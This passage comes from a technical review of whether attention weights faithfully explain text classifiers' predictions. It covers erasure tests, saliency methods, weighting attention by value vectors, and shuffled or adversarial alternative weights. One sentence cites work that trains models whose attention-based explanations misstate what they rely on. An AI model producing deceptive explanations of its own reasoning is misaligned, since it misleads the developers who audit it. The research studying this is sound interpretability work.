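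The gradient order has a built-in advantage because it estimates the effect of changing a weight, and the test changes weights. The comparison is still fair if the question is which positions keep the label from changing. But it shows only that the weight order is worse than an available alternative, not that it is useless.

The number of weights that had to be removed to change the label depended heavily on the encoder. In the flat recurrent models, the label often stayed the same until most of the weights were gone, even though the texts usually ran to dozens or hundreds of words. The label changed much sooner with the convolutional encoder, and sooner still with no encoder. Without an encoder, removing weights in order of size changed the label about as soon as removing them in gradient order, or sooner. Serrano and Smith infer that recurrent encoders spread the evidence in a few words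 across many positions.

They conclude that weights are a noisy indicator of importance and not a justification for a decision. The experiments cover only additive scoring and the final gate of each model, and they exclude texts whose label never changed, even after every weight was removed and the pooled vector was replaced with zeros.

### Inputs unlike the training data

Erasure tests also have a weakness, which Bastings and Filippova describe, citing a 2019 paper by Hooker and colleagues. An input with words erased may be unlike anything in the training data. If the predicted probability then falls, the cause may be that unfamiliarity and not the loss of an important word.

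Serrano and Smith rescaled the weights to reduce this problem, since otherwise the pooled vector would have shrunk towards zero. The rescaled vector is still an average of vectors from the text, but after many removals it consists mainly of vectors that had very low gate weights, a mixture unlike those the classifier was trained on. A label that changes after one removal is therefore easier to interpret than one that changes after 90% of the positions are removed. Comparing several removal orders helps because random removal also produces unusual inputs, though different orders leave different vectors in the average.

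According to Bastings and Filippova, Grimsley and colleagues argued more broadly in 2020 that attention weights cannot be causal explanations, because nobody can change them while keeping the rest of the network fixed. Serrano and Smith, however, did change the final weights in a pooled classifier while keeping the token vectors fixed. The remaining objection is that real text may never produce that combination of weights and vectors.

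### Using methods designed to score input words

Bastings and Filippova find that much of the literature uses heatmaps to learn which input words mattered most, and that the implied user is a developer who needs a faithful answer. Input saliency methods address that question directly. They usually follow the whole computation from the input words to the output, whereas a gate weight describes one step in it, after the encoder may already have mixed the words together.

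Integrated Gradients is one of their examples. For word i and class c, it computes

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_{x_i} f_c\!\left(b + \frac{k}{m}(x - b)\right)\cdot (x_i - b_i)$$

Here x is the sequence of input vectors, $f_c$ is the classifier's output for class c, and b is a baseline such as a sequence of zero vectors. The method moves from the baseline to the real text in m steps and averages the gradients along the way. It uses many steps because the gradient at the real text can be close to zero, even for a word that mattered, when the classifier already fits well.

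They also dismiss convenience as a reason to prefer attention. A gradient takes one line of code, and many of the alternatives to attention need only one forward and one backward pass. They find it ironic that researchers judge attention by comparing it with gradients instead of using the gradients themselves. Bibal and colleagues answer that a classifier learns its attention weights anyway for the sake of accuracy, so it would be useful if they also explained its decisions. This doesn't show that a given classifier's weights are faithful.

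A harder problem for Bastings and Filippova is choosing a saliency method. They endorse none in particular and acknowledge that some are unreliable. Neely and colleagues found that LIME and DeepLIFT produce very different rankings on DistilBERT, so the ranking a developer gets depends on which one replaces attention.

Bastings and Filippova also ask whether text classification was the right task for testing attention. They cite Vashishth and colleagues' finding that random attention weights barely reduce accuracy in text classification, while uniform weights substantially degrade translation. A translation system must find the relevant source words again for each word it writes, but a review classifier can often reach the right label from almost any mixture of the words, because many of them indicate the same label. The small gains that Yang and colleagues obtained over uniform weights are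 consistent with this explanation.

If accuracy barely depends on the weights, training does little to make them track importance closely. Failures on film reviews may therefore not carry over to a task that needs selective weights, such as finding one harmful sentence in a long conversation. Developers can check whether their task needs selective weights by comparing their classifier's accuracy with that of one that averages all positions. High accuracy with random weights would not show that a particular prediction did not depend on the learned weights, since two equally accurate classifiers can disagree on individual texts.

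### Tests since 2025

Few recent faithfulness tests appear to include attention weights as a method in their own right. *Contrast-CAT* (Han, Lee and Lee, 2025) tests twelve ways of ranking tokens on text classifiers built from BERT, a 12-layer transformer. BERT classifies from the vector of a special first token, so it has no separate pooling gate. The closest counterpart in the comparison is the raw attention of BERT's last layer.

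Han and colleagues removed between 10% and 90% of the tokens in ranked order and measured the average fall in the probability of the predicted class. The table summarises that fall across all removal levels. When the highest-ranked tokens are removed first, a larger fall is better.

| Ranking and order of removal | Amazon | Yelp | SST-2 | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, lowest first | 0.133 | 0.093 | 0.249 | 0.158 |
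| Raw attention, highest first | 0.424 | 0.412 | 0.386 | 0.335 |
| Attention rollout, highest first | 0.327 | 0.282 | 0.329 | 0.339 |
| TransAtt, highest first | 0.461 | 0.473 | 0.432 | 0.458 |
| AttCAT, highest first | 0.527 | 0.470 | 0.461 | 0.644 |
| Contrast-CAT, highest first | 0.703 | 0.687 | 0.654 | 0.738 |

Raw attention carries information about token importance, since removing the highest-weighted tokens first hurts the prediction much more than removing the lowest-weighted first. It ranks seventh of the twelve methods on three datasets and eighth on IMDB. TransAtt, which passes relevance backwards through the layers, and AttCAT, which combines activations with gradients, both do better on all four datasets. These results agree with what Serrano and Smith found in older classifiers.

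Contrast-CAT's lead is harder to judge because the method selects its rankings with a test very similar to the one later used to score them. It produces many candidate rankings of a text's tokens, deletes the top tokens of each in turn, and keeps only the rankings whose deletions lower the probability most.

The gradient with respect to the attention weights, used alone, did very badly here, scoring 0.059 to 0.132. In Serrano and Smith's pooled classifiers, ranking by the same kind of gradient had beaten ranking by the weights. Developers therefore cannot assume that a ranking that works for one architecture will work for another.

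Other recent work mostly starts from the sceptical result. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of methods for scoring inputs, still cites the 2019 critique and lists rollout and relevance propagation as the standard replacements for raw attention. In Han and colleagues' test, however, rollout did worse than raw attention on three of the four datasets. In *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers*, Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025) multiply each attention weight by its gradient, with negative gradients set to zero, and average the products over all layers and heads. They include the unmodified weights in their comparison only for completeness.

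Saliency methods need the same scrutiny. In *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) trained LegalBERT, a transformer for legal text, with an added penalty meant to reduce stereotyping. Classification performance did not change, but the tokens that SHAP ranked highest were less able to reproduce the prediction alone. This happened in all five training runs, and a control penalty with shuffled word pairs had the same effect. Faithfulness depends on how a model was trained as well as on the explanation method, so a developer who retrains a classifier has to test its explanations again.

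None of these comparisons used an attention probe. Serrano and Smith found that the weights did worse in models whose encoders mixed in context. A language model mixes context into its activations over many layers, so their results suggest some caution about probe heatmaps. Repeating their procedure on a probe would take little compute, because the language model's activations stay fixed and each removal only requires rescaling the gate weights and recomputing the weighted sum.

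## The view that weights must be read together with the values they multiply

Supporters and critics of heatmaps both rank tokens by their weights alone. A third view is that a weight means little without the value it multiplies. The classifier has already computed that value, so a developer could display it beside the weight.

### The effect of removing one token

Take a single gate with output y and a token with weight a and value v. Hold all scores and values fixed, and let m be the gate's output without that token, once the other weights have grown to sum to 1 again. The full output is a mixture of the two:

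$$y = a\,v + (1-a)\,m$$

Solving for m and subtracting it from y gives the difference that the token's presence makes:

$$y - m = \frac{a\,(v-y)}{1-a} = a\,(v-m)$$

This is the formula used earlier to bound the effect of a small weight, with its sign reversed. In its last form, the weight multiplies the difference between the token's value and what the other tokens would have produced without it.

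The gradient of y with respect to the token's score s has a similar form. Raising s by a tiny amount δ adds a(1 − a)δ to the token's own weight and takes $a\,a_u\,\delta$ from every other token u. Multiplying these changes by the values and adding them up gives

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial s} = a\,(v-y)$$

*Gradient Dynamics of Attention* (2025) derives the same expression for attention inside transformers, with the training loss in place of the output. This expression is also the factor that changed the scores in Varre and colleagues' model.

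The gradient and the effect of removal can differ widely for a dominant token. Suppose a token has a weight of 0.99 and a value of −3, and the rest of the text would give 2. The gate's output is then −2.95. Removing the token would raise the output by 4.95, but the gradient is only −0.05 because the weight is already close to its maximum of 1.

A heavily weighted token whose value equals the gate's output has no effect by either measure. For example, if three tokens have weights 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 and values 1, 3 and −1, the output is 1. Removing the first token leaves the output at 1, while removing the second, which has an eighth of the first token's weight, lowers it to 0.78. The first token is redundant rather than unused, because it would also produce an output of 1 on its own.

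Engineers use the same arithmetic to save memory in language models. These models store a key vector, used to compute the score, and a value vector for each earlier token, and the software must discard some of these vectors when a text is long. *DropKV* (2026) proves the removal formula for any set of discarded tokens. The terms a(v − y) add up, and the divisor becomes one minus the total weight discarded. *CAOTE* (2025) gives an example in which including the values changes which token can be discarded with the least change to the output. *Monte Carlo Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* (2026) states that a token matters only if it has a non-negligible weight and a value that differs from the current output.

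### Contributions in "not a good film"

The table adds up both gates of the film-review example. The last column shows how much the token's presence changes the classifier's output.

| Token | Contribution | a(v − y) | Effect of presence |
|---|---|---|---|
| not | −1.83 | −1.05 | −2.60 |
| a | 0 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| good | 1.06 | 0.93 | 1.41 |
| film | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

"Good" has the highest weight when the two heatmaps are averaged, but "not" contributes the most, and in the opposite direction from "good". Removing "not" from gate A raises that gate's output from −1.38 to +1.15. Removing it from both gates raises the classifier's output from −0.66 to +1.94, which reverses the label. Removing "good" instead lowers the classifier's output to −2.07.

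In gate B, "film" contributes +0.11 to the output, yet removing it raises the output from 0.72 to 0.79, because its value of 0.5 is below the weighted average. A token can add a positive term to the sum and still lower the output by taking weight from tokens with higher values.

Serrano and Smith's erasure tests give this view some experimental support. Their most efficient removal order was often the one based on the gradient multiplied by the weight, and in a linear two-class classifier that product is proportional to the token's contribution.

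### Vector lengths in transformers

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, argued that attention weights in transformers must be read together with the vectors they multiply. An attention head outputs a weighted sum of transformed token vectors f(x). They proposed replacing the weight α with the length of the product, ‖αf(x)‖, and compared the two measures on 992 Wikipedia passages in all 144 heads of BERT.

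Clark and colleagues had found that BERT gives large weights to commas, full stops and the separator token that marks the end of a passage, yet changing the weights on the separator did not affect BERT's predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues later found that the transformed vectors at these tokens are short, which likely explains this result. Separators with larger weights tended to have shorter vectors, with a rank correlation of −0.69, compared with −0.06 for ordinary tokens. BERT also appears to reduce the influence of common words through their vectors. A word's rarity correlated at 0.75 with the length of its vector but at only 0.06 with its weight.

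They also tested the products against human judgement, using a German-to-English translation system and hand-made records of which source word matches which translated word. For each English word the system had just read, they picked the German word with the largest weight or the longest product. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% with weights and 25.0% with products, compared with 28.4% for fast_align, a dedicated alignment program. The best layer also had the longest average products, so a user could have found it without the hand-made records. When they instead matched German words with the English word about to be produced, choosing the layer this way gave an error rate of 83.0%, although products still had a lower error rate than weights in the best layer.

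Lengths have no sign, so they cannot show whether "not" and "good" push the output in opposite directions. A weight can also affect the output when its product with the value vector has length zero. If a separator with a zero vector holds 90% of a head's weight, removing it makes the head's output ten times as large, because that weight goes to the other tokens. This fits Clark and colleagues' suggestion that attention to the separator in BERT switches a head off when the head has nothing useful to add. Brunner and colleagues' "effective attention" instead discards the part of the weights that cannot affect the output.

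### Scores and values during training

Sun and Lu (2020), in *Understanding Attention for Text Classification*, studied how scores and values develop together in a pooled classifier. Their main model has no encoder, so a word's gate score and value are the same in every text. They call the value the word's polarity score. From their analysis of training, they predict that words associated with one label end up with large gate scores and values of the matching sign, while both numbers stay small for neutral words.

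The prediction depends on a scaling factor λ, which divides every gate score before the softmax. With λ at 10, the trained models generally behaved as predicted on three two-class datasets. With λ at 100, positive words in film-review sentences had lower gate scores than neutral words and would have ranked below them in a heatmap. Accuracy hardly changed, at 81.2% compared with 82.2%. The weights had become almost uniform, and a developer who looked only at them would have missed that the model relied on the values, which had grown larger.

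The analysis attributes the problem to the overlap between the query vector and the vector that produces the values. When the two point in similar directions, positive words get higher scores and negative words get lower ones. Opposite directions reverse this effect. Penalizing the overlap gave both positive and negative words higher scores than neutral ones, even when λ was large, but did not significantly improve accuracy. McKenzie and colleagues' softmax probe is designed so that the two vectors point in the same direction.

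Sun and Lu regard the gate score as an absolute measure of a word's importance and the weight as a relative one. In the review "is this progress", all three words had negative scores, and the neutral word "progress" got the largest weight only because its score was the least negative. Weights from different texts are therefore hard to compare. Calling the score absolute is an overstatement, though, because adding a constant to all of a gate's scores changes no weight. Sun and Lu avoid this problem in their plots by comparing a word's score with those of neutral words.

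### Value-weighted attention in Chinchilla

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model. They studied how it picks the letter of the correct answer to a multiple-choice question. They first identified 45 components, including 32 attention heads, that accounted for 80% of the positive direct effect on the correct letter.

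To sort the heads, they multiplied each attention weight by the length of the value vector at that position, so that a position would stand out only if attending to it conveyed information. Some heads attended mostly to the correct letter, whichever it was. Others attended mostly to one fixed letter, to all four letters, or to the last few tokens.

They also describe a case where separating the two factors helped. Chinchilla did poorly when numbers replaced the letters A to D. In informal checks, the values at the number positions seemed intact, but the heads gave those positions almost no weight. A plot of the products alone would have shown that the contribution was missing, but not which factor had failed.

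The product of a weight and its value describes only one step of the computation. For example, one attention head had a small direct effect on the answer but a large total effect, because it changed the attention weights in later heads. A pooled classifier with one layer of gates has no later heads, so this limit applies to the language model beneath an attention probe but not to the probe's own weighted sum.

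### Training the values to differ

Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, looked for a way to train recurrent classifiers so that their weights would track the input words. They suspected that nothing in training made the network keep information about each word in that word's state, since training used only the label of the whole text.

They tried four remedies. Two put the original word vector into the state, by appending it ("concat") or by adding it ("residual"). A third, "tying", adds a penalty proportional to the average squared distance between each state $h_t$ and its word vector $e_t$:

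$$\frac{\delta}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert h_t - e_t\rVert^2$$

where δ sets the strength of the penalty. The fourth hides 15% of the words and trains the network to predict them alongside the label.

To see what the remedies changed, they moved the classifier's bias into the values, which makes the output a weighted average of per-token outputs. Each per-token output is what the classifier would give if that token had all the weight. They converted these outputs to probabilities and averaged them over the tokens of correctly classified texts. If the average is close to the probability for the whole text, most tokens would produce much the same answer alone.

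The table compares the standard and tied models for additive gates. F1 is an accuracy measure with a maximum of 100. The third column gives the points lost when the trained weights are shuffled within each text.

| Dataset | F1, standard and tied | F1 lost by shuffling, standard and tied | Per-token probability, standard and tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film review sentences | 84.2, 83.5 | 5.0, 18.0 | 0.712, 0.586 |
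| World or business news | 95.9, 95.0 | 3.9, 14.6 | 0.887, 0.615 |
| Baseball or hockey posts | 90.9, 91.4 | 14.1, 43.2 | 0.811, 0.577 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 88.3, 87.1 | 13.4, 43.3 | 0.625, 0.533 |
| Hospital records, anaemia | 92.4, 91.3 | 22.4, 27.6 | 0.568, 0.531 |

The removal formula explains why the second and third measures move together. In the standard news classifier, most tokens would give nearly the same answer alone, so v − y is small almost everywhere and the weights have little effect on the output. Tying brings neutral words closer to the decision threshold, so it matters which words get the weight. Tying and word prediction lowered the per-token probability on all five datasets with both additive and dot-product gates. The residual connection was less reliable and raised the probability on four of the five datasets with dot-product gates.

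These results show that the tied models depend more on their weights, but not that the highest weights fall on the words that decide the label. A low average probability would also be consistent with a model that gives high weights to the wrong words. Tutek and Šnajder define relevant words by human judgement, which measures plausibility, and they acknowledge that most of their datasets lack human-marked words to check against.

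The remedy may be less effective in models with more layers. In preliminary tests on IMDB, replacing the standard model's weights with uniform ones lowered F1 by 10.0 points with one recurrent layer, 3.1 with two and 1.2 with three. The drop for the tied model was 56.2 points with one layer and 7.6 with three, although some other three-layer models did not follow the trend. These tests don't support conclusions about language models with dozens of layers, but a developer can check an attention probe by printing the values its weights multiply. If they are nearly equal across a text, the heatmap explains little about that prediction.

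Other changes to training have had mixed results. According to Bibal and colleagues, Chrysostomou and Aletras multiplied each term of the sum by another learned factor specific to the word, and their explanations were better than those from several standard methods. Meister and colleagues found that making the weights sparser generally reduced their agreement with other explanation methods.

### Contributions need a reference point

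Contributions can also mislead, because they can change when the classifier's predictions do not. In the film example, adding 3 to each of gate A's values and subtracting 3 from the classifier's bias changes no prediction. Gate A's weights sum to 1, so its output rises by exactly 3 in every text, and the bias cancels the rise. But the value of "not" becomes 0, so its contribution is also 0, while "a" contributes 0.25. A ranking by contribution would then put "not" last.

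Training does not necessarily determine how the constant is split between a gate's values and the classifier's output. If each has a trainable bias, both biases receive the same gradient at every step, so plain gradient descent preserves their initial difference.

Vector lengths can also misrepresent what a head gathers from each token. The transformed vectors that Kobayashi and colleagues measured include a bias that is identical for every token. This bias adds the same vector to the head's output however the weights are distributed, but the measured lengths include it as part of each token's contribution.

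The quantity a(v − y) avoids the problem because adding a constant to every value raises v and y equally. It measures each token against the gate's own output for that text. However, these terms always sum to zero, so they cannot account for the output as a whole. If every token in a review has a value of −3, each term is zero even though the output is strongly negative. The terms show which tokens raise or lower the output relative to its current value, but explaining that value requires a different reference point.

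With one gate, the decision threshold can serve as the zero point for the values. Tutek and Šnajder moved the bias b into each value v, giving v + b, which stays the same when a constant is added to every value and subtracted from the bias. A token with a positive v + b favours the positive label. With several gates, the zero point is ambiguous again. Adding 1 to gate A's values and subtracting 1 from gate B's changes neither the output nor the bias, but it changes the contribution of "not" from −1.83 to −1.30 and that of "good" from 1.06 to 0.67. A developer could set each gate's zero at its average output over a set of ordinary texts, provided the developer identifies the set in the display.

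Classifiers with several classes also need a reference among the classes. Adding the same amount to every class's score before the softmax leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only differences between the scores affect the prediction. In their study of multiple-choice questions, Lieberum and colleagues isolated the choice of answer letter by subtracting the average over the four letters. They note that subtracting the average over the whole vocabulary would also pick up components that only suppress other words. For a news classifier, multiplying a token's weight by the difference between its "sport" and "politics" values shows which of the two labels the token supports.

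The problem with constants arises because the weights sum to 1. If a classifier instead uses a separate sigmoid for each token and adds up the products without dividing by the length, a constant added to the values changes the output by different amounts in different texts, so the bias cannot cancel it. Removing a token in such a classifier subtracts exactly av, so the token's raw contribution equals its removal effect.

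### When the terms no longer add up

All of this assumes that the classifier reads the pooled vector linearly. Suppose instead that it pools two tokens, each with a weight of 0.5 and a value of 2, and outputs the amount by which the sum exceeds 1. The sum is 2 and the output is 1. Setting either product to zero reduces the sum to 1 and the output to 0. By this test, each token accounts for the whole output, so the two effects add up to twice the output.

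The removal formula still gives the change in the pooled vector, but the developer has to run the rest of the network to find the change in the output. The gradient formula survives in a local form. If p is the pooled vector, h the token's vector and F the network that follows, the gradient with respect to the token's score is

$$a\,\nabla F(p)\cdot(h-p)$$

Each token's value now depends on p, and therefore on every other token in the text. This value describes only small changes and can miss a threshold like the one in the example.

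With max pooling, the result is even further from a sum of per-token contributions. In the AlphaEvolve probe that Kramár and colleagues describe, removing a token from the pooling has an effect only if that token supplies the largest or smallest product in a channel. Removing the token with the largest product lowers the maximum only to the second-largest product. If two tokens have products of 2.63 and 2.60, removing the first lowers the maximum by 0.03, while removing both could lower it to zero. For such a probe, a developer could show the tokens with the two largest products in each channel, along with those products, instead of colouring the whole text.

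## Whether it matters that other weights give the same prediction

Gate A's output for "not a good film" is a single number, −1.38, and many other sets of four weights would produce it from the same values. Critics of heatmaps argue that if a classifier would have made the same prediction by weighting quite different words, the words it did weight can't be the reason for the prediction. Defenders answer that the weights the classifier computed describe what it did, even if others would have given the same prediction.

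### Shuffled and adversarial weights

Jain and Wallace changed the weights of their trained classifiers while holding every token vector fixed. In the simpler of two tests, they shuffled each text's weights among its positions 100 times and recorded the median change in the prediction. They measured change as total variation distance (TVD), which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the class probabilities. With two classes, TVD is the size of the change in either class's probability.

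For one negative film review, the classifier gave a probability of 0.01 that the review was positive, and its heatmap highlighted the word "waste". Shuffling the weights changed that probability by a median of 0.006. Jain and Wallace found many texts in which the largest weight was high and shuffling still made little difference. The clearest exception was hospital records that the classifier labelled as diabetic, where shuffling changed the predictions a lot. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words reliably identify these patients, so the prediction fails when the weight moves to other words.

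They plot these results but do not state what share of predictions stayed the same. In Tutek and Šnajder's tests, shuffling lowered the standard classifiers' F1 scores by between 3.9 and 22.4 points, depending on the dataset. Bibal and colleagues report that when Mohankumar and colleagues repeated the shuffling on several language tasks in 2020, the outputs again changed little.

In the second test, Jain and Wallace searched for weights as different as possible from the originals. They measured the difference by the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD). For two sets of weights α and β with average m, it is

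$$\mathrm{JSD}(\alpha,\beta) = \frac12\sum_t \alpha_t \ln\frac{\alpha_t}{m_t} + \frac12\sum_t \beta_t \ln\frac{\beta_t}{m_t}$$

The JSD is 0 for identical weights and reaches its maximum, ln 2 or about 0.69, when the two sets put weight on entirely different positions. Starting from the classifier's own weights $\hat\alpha$, the search looked for k alternatives that

$$\text{maximise}\quad \sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathrm{JSD}(\alpha^{(i)},\hat\alpha) + \frac{1}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i<j}\mathrm{JSD}(\alpha^{(i)},\alpha^{(j)})$$

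while keeping the TVD from the original prediction at or below 0.01. The second term pushes the alternatives away from each other. In practice, the search used a heavy penalty for exceeding the limit, and Jain and Wallace then kept the largest JSD among the alternatives that respected it.

For the "waste" review, the search found alternative weights that highlight "was" and leave the predicted probability at 0.01. In many other texts, the JSD between the original and alternative weights came close to its maximum. A high original weight on one word made such alternatives only slightly harder to find, though records labelled as diabetic were again an exception.

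The limit of 0.01 allows larger changes in the output when a classifier is confident. A probability of 0.01 corresponds to an output y of −4.60, and 0.02 corresponds to −3.89, so any weights that keep the output below −3.89 pass the test. At a probability of 0.50, the same limit keeps the output within 0.04 of zero. The search may therefore have found such different weights partly because confident predictions barely change when the output does.

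### Counting the free directions

Some freedom is unavoidable. Suppose a two-class classifier has one gate and fixed values. Changing each weight by $\delta_t$ keeps the weights' sum and the output the same if

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\delta_t = 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{t=1}^{T}\delta_t v_t = 0$$

These two linear conditions on the T weights leave T − 2 independent directions in which the weights can change, or T − 1 if all the values are equal. A 100-token text whose values are not all equal therefore has 98 such directions. Softmax weights are always above zero, so a small enough step in any of these directions gives another valid set of weights.

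Preserving the whole pooled vector of d numbers is a stricter condition than preserving the output, and it leaves at least T − d − 1 directions in which the weights over T tokens can change. With a pooled vector of 256 numbers, a 179-token review may have no such directions, although it still has 177 that preserve a two-class output. Extra gates add freedom because a change in one gate can cancel a change in another. With G gates, G(T − 1) − 1 directions preserve the output, so eight gates and 100 tokens give 791.

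The number of other sets of weights that give the same prediction depends on the length of the text and the shape of the classifier, and hardly at all on what the gate has learned. A gate that always finds the decisive words has the same number of alternatives as one that weights words at random, so this number cannot show whether weights explain predictions. It is more useful to measure how far the weights can move before one of them reaches zero.

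In "not a good film", gate A's values are −3, 0, 2 and 0, and its four weights can change in two independent ways without changing the output. One moves weight between "a" and "film", which both have a value of zero. The other moves weight from "not" and "good" to "a" in a fixed ratio. Moving as much weight as possible to "a" leaves 0.46 on "not", 0.54 on "a" and none on the other two words. The output is still −1.38, but the heatmap now highlights "a" most strongly. The JSD from the original weights is only 0.21, because "not" has the only negative value and must keep a weight between 0.46 and 0.68 to give this output. The weight on "good" can be anything from 0 to 0.32.

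A similar limit holds in general. Suppose a gate's output y is positive, a group of tokens has values of at most M, and every other token has a value of at most c, with c below y. If the group's total weight is W, the output is at most WM + (1 − W)c, so

$$W \ge \frac{y-c}{M-c}$$

With the signs reversed, this gives 1.38/3 = 0.46 for "not". If a few words in a diabetic patient's record have much higher values than the rest, they must keep much of the weight, which would explain the exception in both of Jain and Wallace's tests. In a review full of praise, the limit applies only to the total weight on the words of praise, and weight can move freely among words with equal values.

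With a second gate, the weights can vary more without changing the prediction. If gate B's output fell from 0.72 to 0, gate A's could rise to −0.66 without changing the total, and "not" would need a weight of only 0.22 in gate A. A developer can compute the range of possible weights for any classifier that applies a linear function to its pooled vector, using linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints, and can display these ranges beside the weights.

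### The reply from Wiegreffe and Pinter

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, rejected the argument from alternative weights because a classifier computes its weights with a gate trained alongside its other parts. Jain and Wallace detached the weights from that gate and chose new ones separately for each text, so they did not show that any trained classifier would produce the new weights.

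Counting parameters supports this objection. A dot-product gate has one query of d numbers, and preserving its outputs on N texts imposes N conditions. Once N exceeds d, there may not be a different query that meets them all, although retraining the rest of the network gives more parameters to adjust. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that the trained gate may be unlikely to produce their adversarial weights.

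Wiegreffe and Pinter also reply that people use attention weights as "an explanation; not *the* explanation", so finding another possible explanation does not make the first one false. In an earlier version of their paper, Jain and Wallace argued that the words "waste" and "was" could not both be responsible for the same prediction. They omitted this claim from the published version and concluded that the weights do not provide a unique explanation. They still maintained that a model should highlight every plausible explanation, but allowed that others may be content with a sufficient one.

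### Classifiers that do not need learned weights

Wiegreffe and Pinter then proposed four tests, using the same kind of recurrent classifier and six of Jain and Wallace's seven two-class datasets. They first retrained each classifier with every weight fixed at 1/T. The table gives F1 scores out of 100.

| Dataset | Learned weights | Uniform weights | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital records, diabetes | 77.5 | 70.6 | 6.9 |
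| Hospital records, anaemia | 93.8 | 89.9 | 3.9 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 90.2 | 87.9 | 2.3 |
| Film review sentences (SST) | 83.1 | 82.2 | 0.9 |
| Baseball or hockey posts | 94.2 | 93.4 | 0.8 |
| World or business news | 96.4 | 96.0 | 0.4 |

"Attention is not not Explanation" concludes that the sports posts and the news articles are poor test cases, since a task that does not need attention cannot show whether attention explains anything. The paper drops both datasets but keeps the film review sentences as a borderline case, although the difference in score between learned and uniform attention weights is almost the same there as for the sports posts.

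The test shows whether a task needs learned weights, but a trained classifier may depend on its weights even when the task does not need them. Tutek and Šnajder's standard classifier for the same sports posts lost 14.1 F1 points when they shuffled its weights. Training with uniform weights lets a network adjust its values to suit them, which a network already trained with other weights cannot do. A developer can find out whether an existing classifier depends on its weights by replacing them without retraining.

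*SPD-MetaFormer is what you need for small-data brain decoding* (2026) applies the uniform-weight control to classifiers of brain signals. Making the weights uniform changed average performance by at most 0.36 points across six combinations of architecture and dataset. The learned weights were already nearly uniform, as measured by their entropy, which is highest when weights are uniform. Measuring entropy helps explain a null result, because uniform weights may do as well either when the learned weights are almost uniform or when the values are so similar that the weights hardly matter.

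### How much the weights vary between training runs

Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained eight copies of each classifier from different random starts and compared their weights. The differences between copies arise without anyone trying to produce them, so they give a baseline for judging adversarial weights. The weights were surprisingly stable on film review sentences but varied a great deal on hospital records of patients without diabetes, which makes the large divergences that Jain and Wallace found on those records less striking.

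*On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed* (2019) also reports that attention weights were extremely unstable across random seeds on some datasets, especially the diabetes records. Averaging the network's parameters during training made the attention weights more stable.

This variation weakens Jain and Wallace's adversarial result for the diabetes records but supports their broader point. Ordinary training can produce classifiers that weight different words in the same text. Each heatmap may correctly show where its classifier put its weight, but retraining may produce a different heatmap, so neither reliably shows which words in the record indicate the diagnosis.

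### An adversary trained on the whole dataset

To meet their own objection, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained complete classifiers to imitate the original one's predictions while using different weights. For each text, with subscript a for the adversary and b for the original, the training loss was

$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a,\hat y_b) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a\,\|\,\alpha_b)$$

KL is another measure of how much two sets of weights differ, and λ sets how strongly training pushes them apart. Unlike Jain and Wallace's search, this adversary must use the same trained parameters for every text. The table compares training for imitation alone (λ = 0) with training that also pushes strongly towards different weights (λ = 0.001).

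| Dataset | JSD, λ = 0 | JSD, λ = 0.001 | Average TVD, λ = 0.001 | F1, original and λ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.098 | 0.646 | 0.051 | 77.5, 69.0 |
| Anaemia | 0.056 | 0.576 | 0.030 | 93.8, 93.8 |
| Film review sentences | 0.075 | 0.623 | 0.038 | 83.1, 81.5 |
| IMDB | 0.043 | 0.615 | 0.022 | 90.2, 90.5 |

A classifier trained only to match the original model's predictions ended up with similar weights, although its loss did not reward similar weights. This suggests that the weights are not arbitrary products of training, at least when the architecture and data stay the same. But when the loss rewarded different weights, training produced them. On IMDB, the weights differed almost as much as two sets can, and accuracy did not fall. On the diabetes records, a comparable difference lowered F1 by 8.5 points. When the loss rewarded difference less strongly, all four datasets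 had adversarial models with a JSD above 0.4 and an F1 within one point of the original.

It is most informative to compare how quickly predictions change as the weights move apart. In their conference slides, Wiegreffe and Pinter explain that this would support using the weights as faithful explanations only if the predictions changed quickly. On most datasets they changed slowly at first, and on film review sentences the weights could diverge almost without limit with no further change in the predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that Jain and Wallace had considerably exaggerated how easily weights can change, because Jain and Wallace searched separately for each text and so found larger differences in weights with smaller changes in predictions. Even in Wiegreffe and Pinter's stricter test, very different weights could give nearly the same predictions.

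Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, went further and trained models whose weights misstate what they rely on.

### Lending the weights to a simpler model

In their remaining test, Wiegreffe and Pinter checked whether one classifier's weights are useful to another. They built a simple model that processes each token without access to its neighbours and then pools the results. They trained and tested it with weights fixed in advance for each text. The table gives its F1 on the same scale as before.

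| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film review sentences | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 40.4 | 87.3 | 81.2 | 86.3 |
| Learned by the simple model | 69.9 | 92.0 | 81.7 | 88.8 |
| Original recurrent classifier | 75.3 | 93.1 | 82.4 | 90.5 |
| Adversary, λ = 0.001 | 50.3 | 93.2 | 59.2 | 70.0 |

On all four datasets, the simple model did better with the recurrent classifier's weights than with weights it learned itself. With the recurrent classifier's weights, it also beat the recurrent classifiers trained with uniform weights, though only by 0.2 points on film review sentences. Wiegreffe and Pinter take this as evidence that the weights contain some information about token importance that does not depend on one model.

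Some of the benefit may come from context, because the recurrent classifier computes each weight after processing the surrounding words. The weight on "good" can therefore give the simple model information that the word alone does not, such as whether "not" came before it. The borrowed weights are useful either way, but they may both mark important words and carry information from the whole text.

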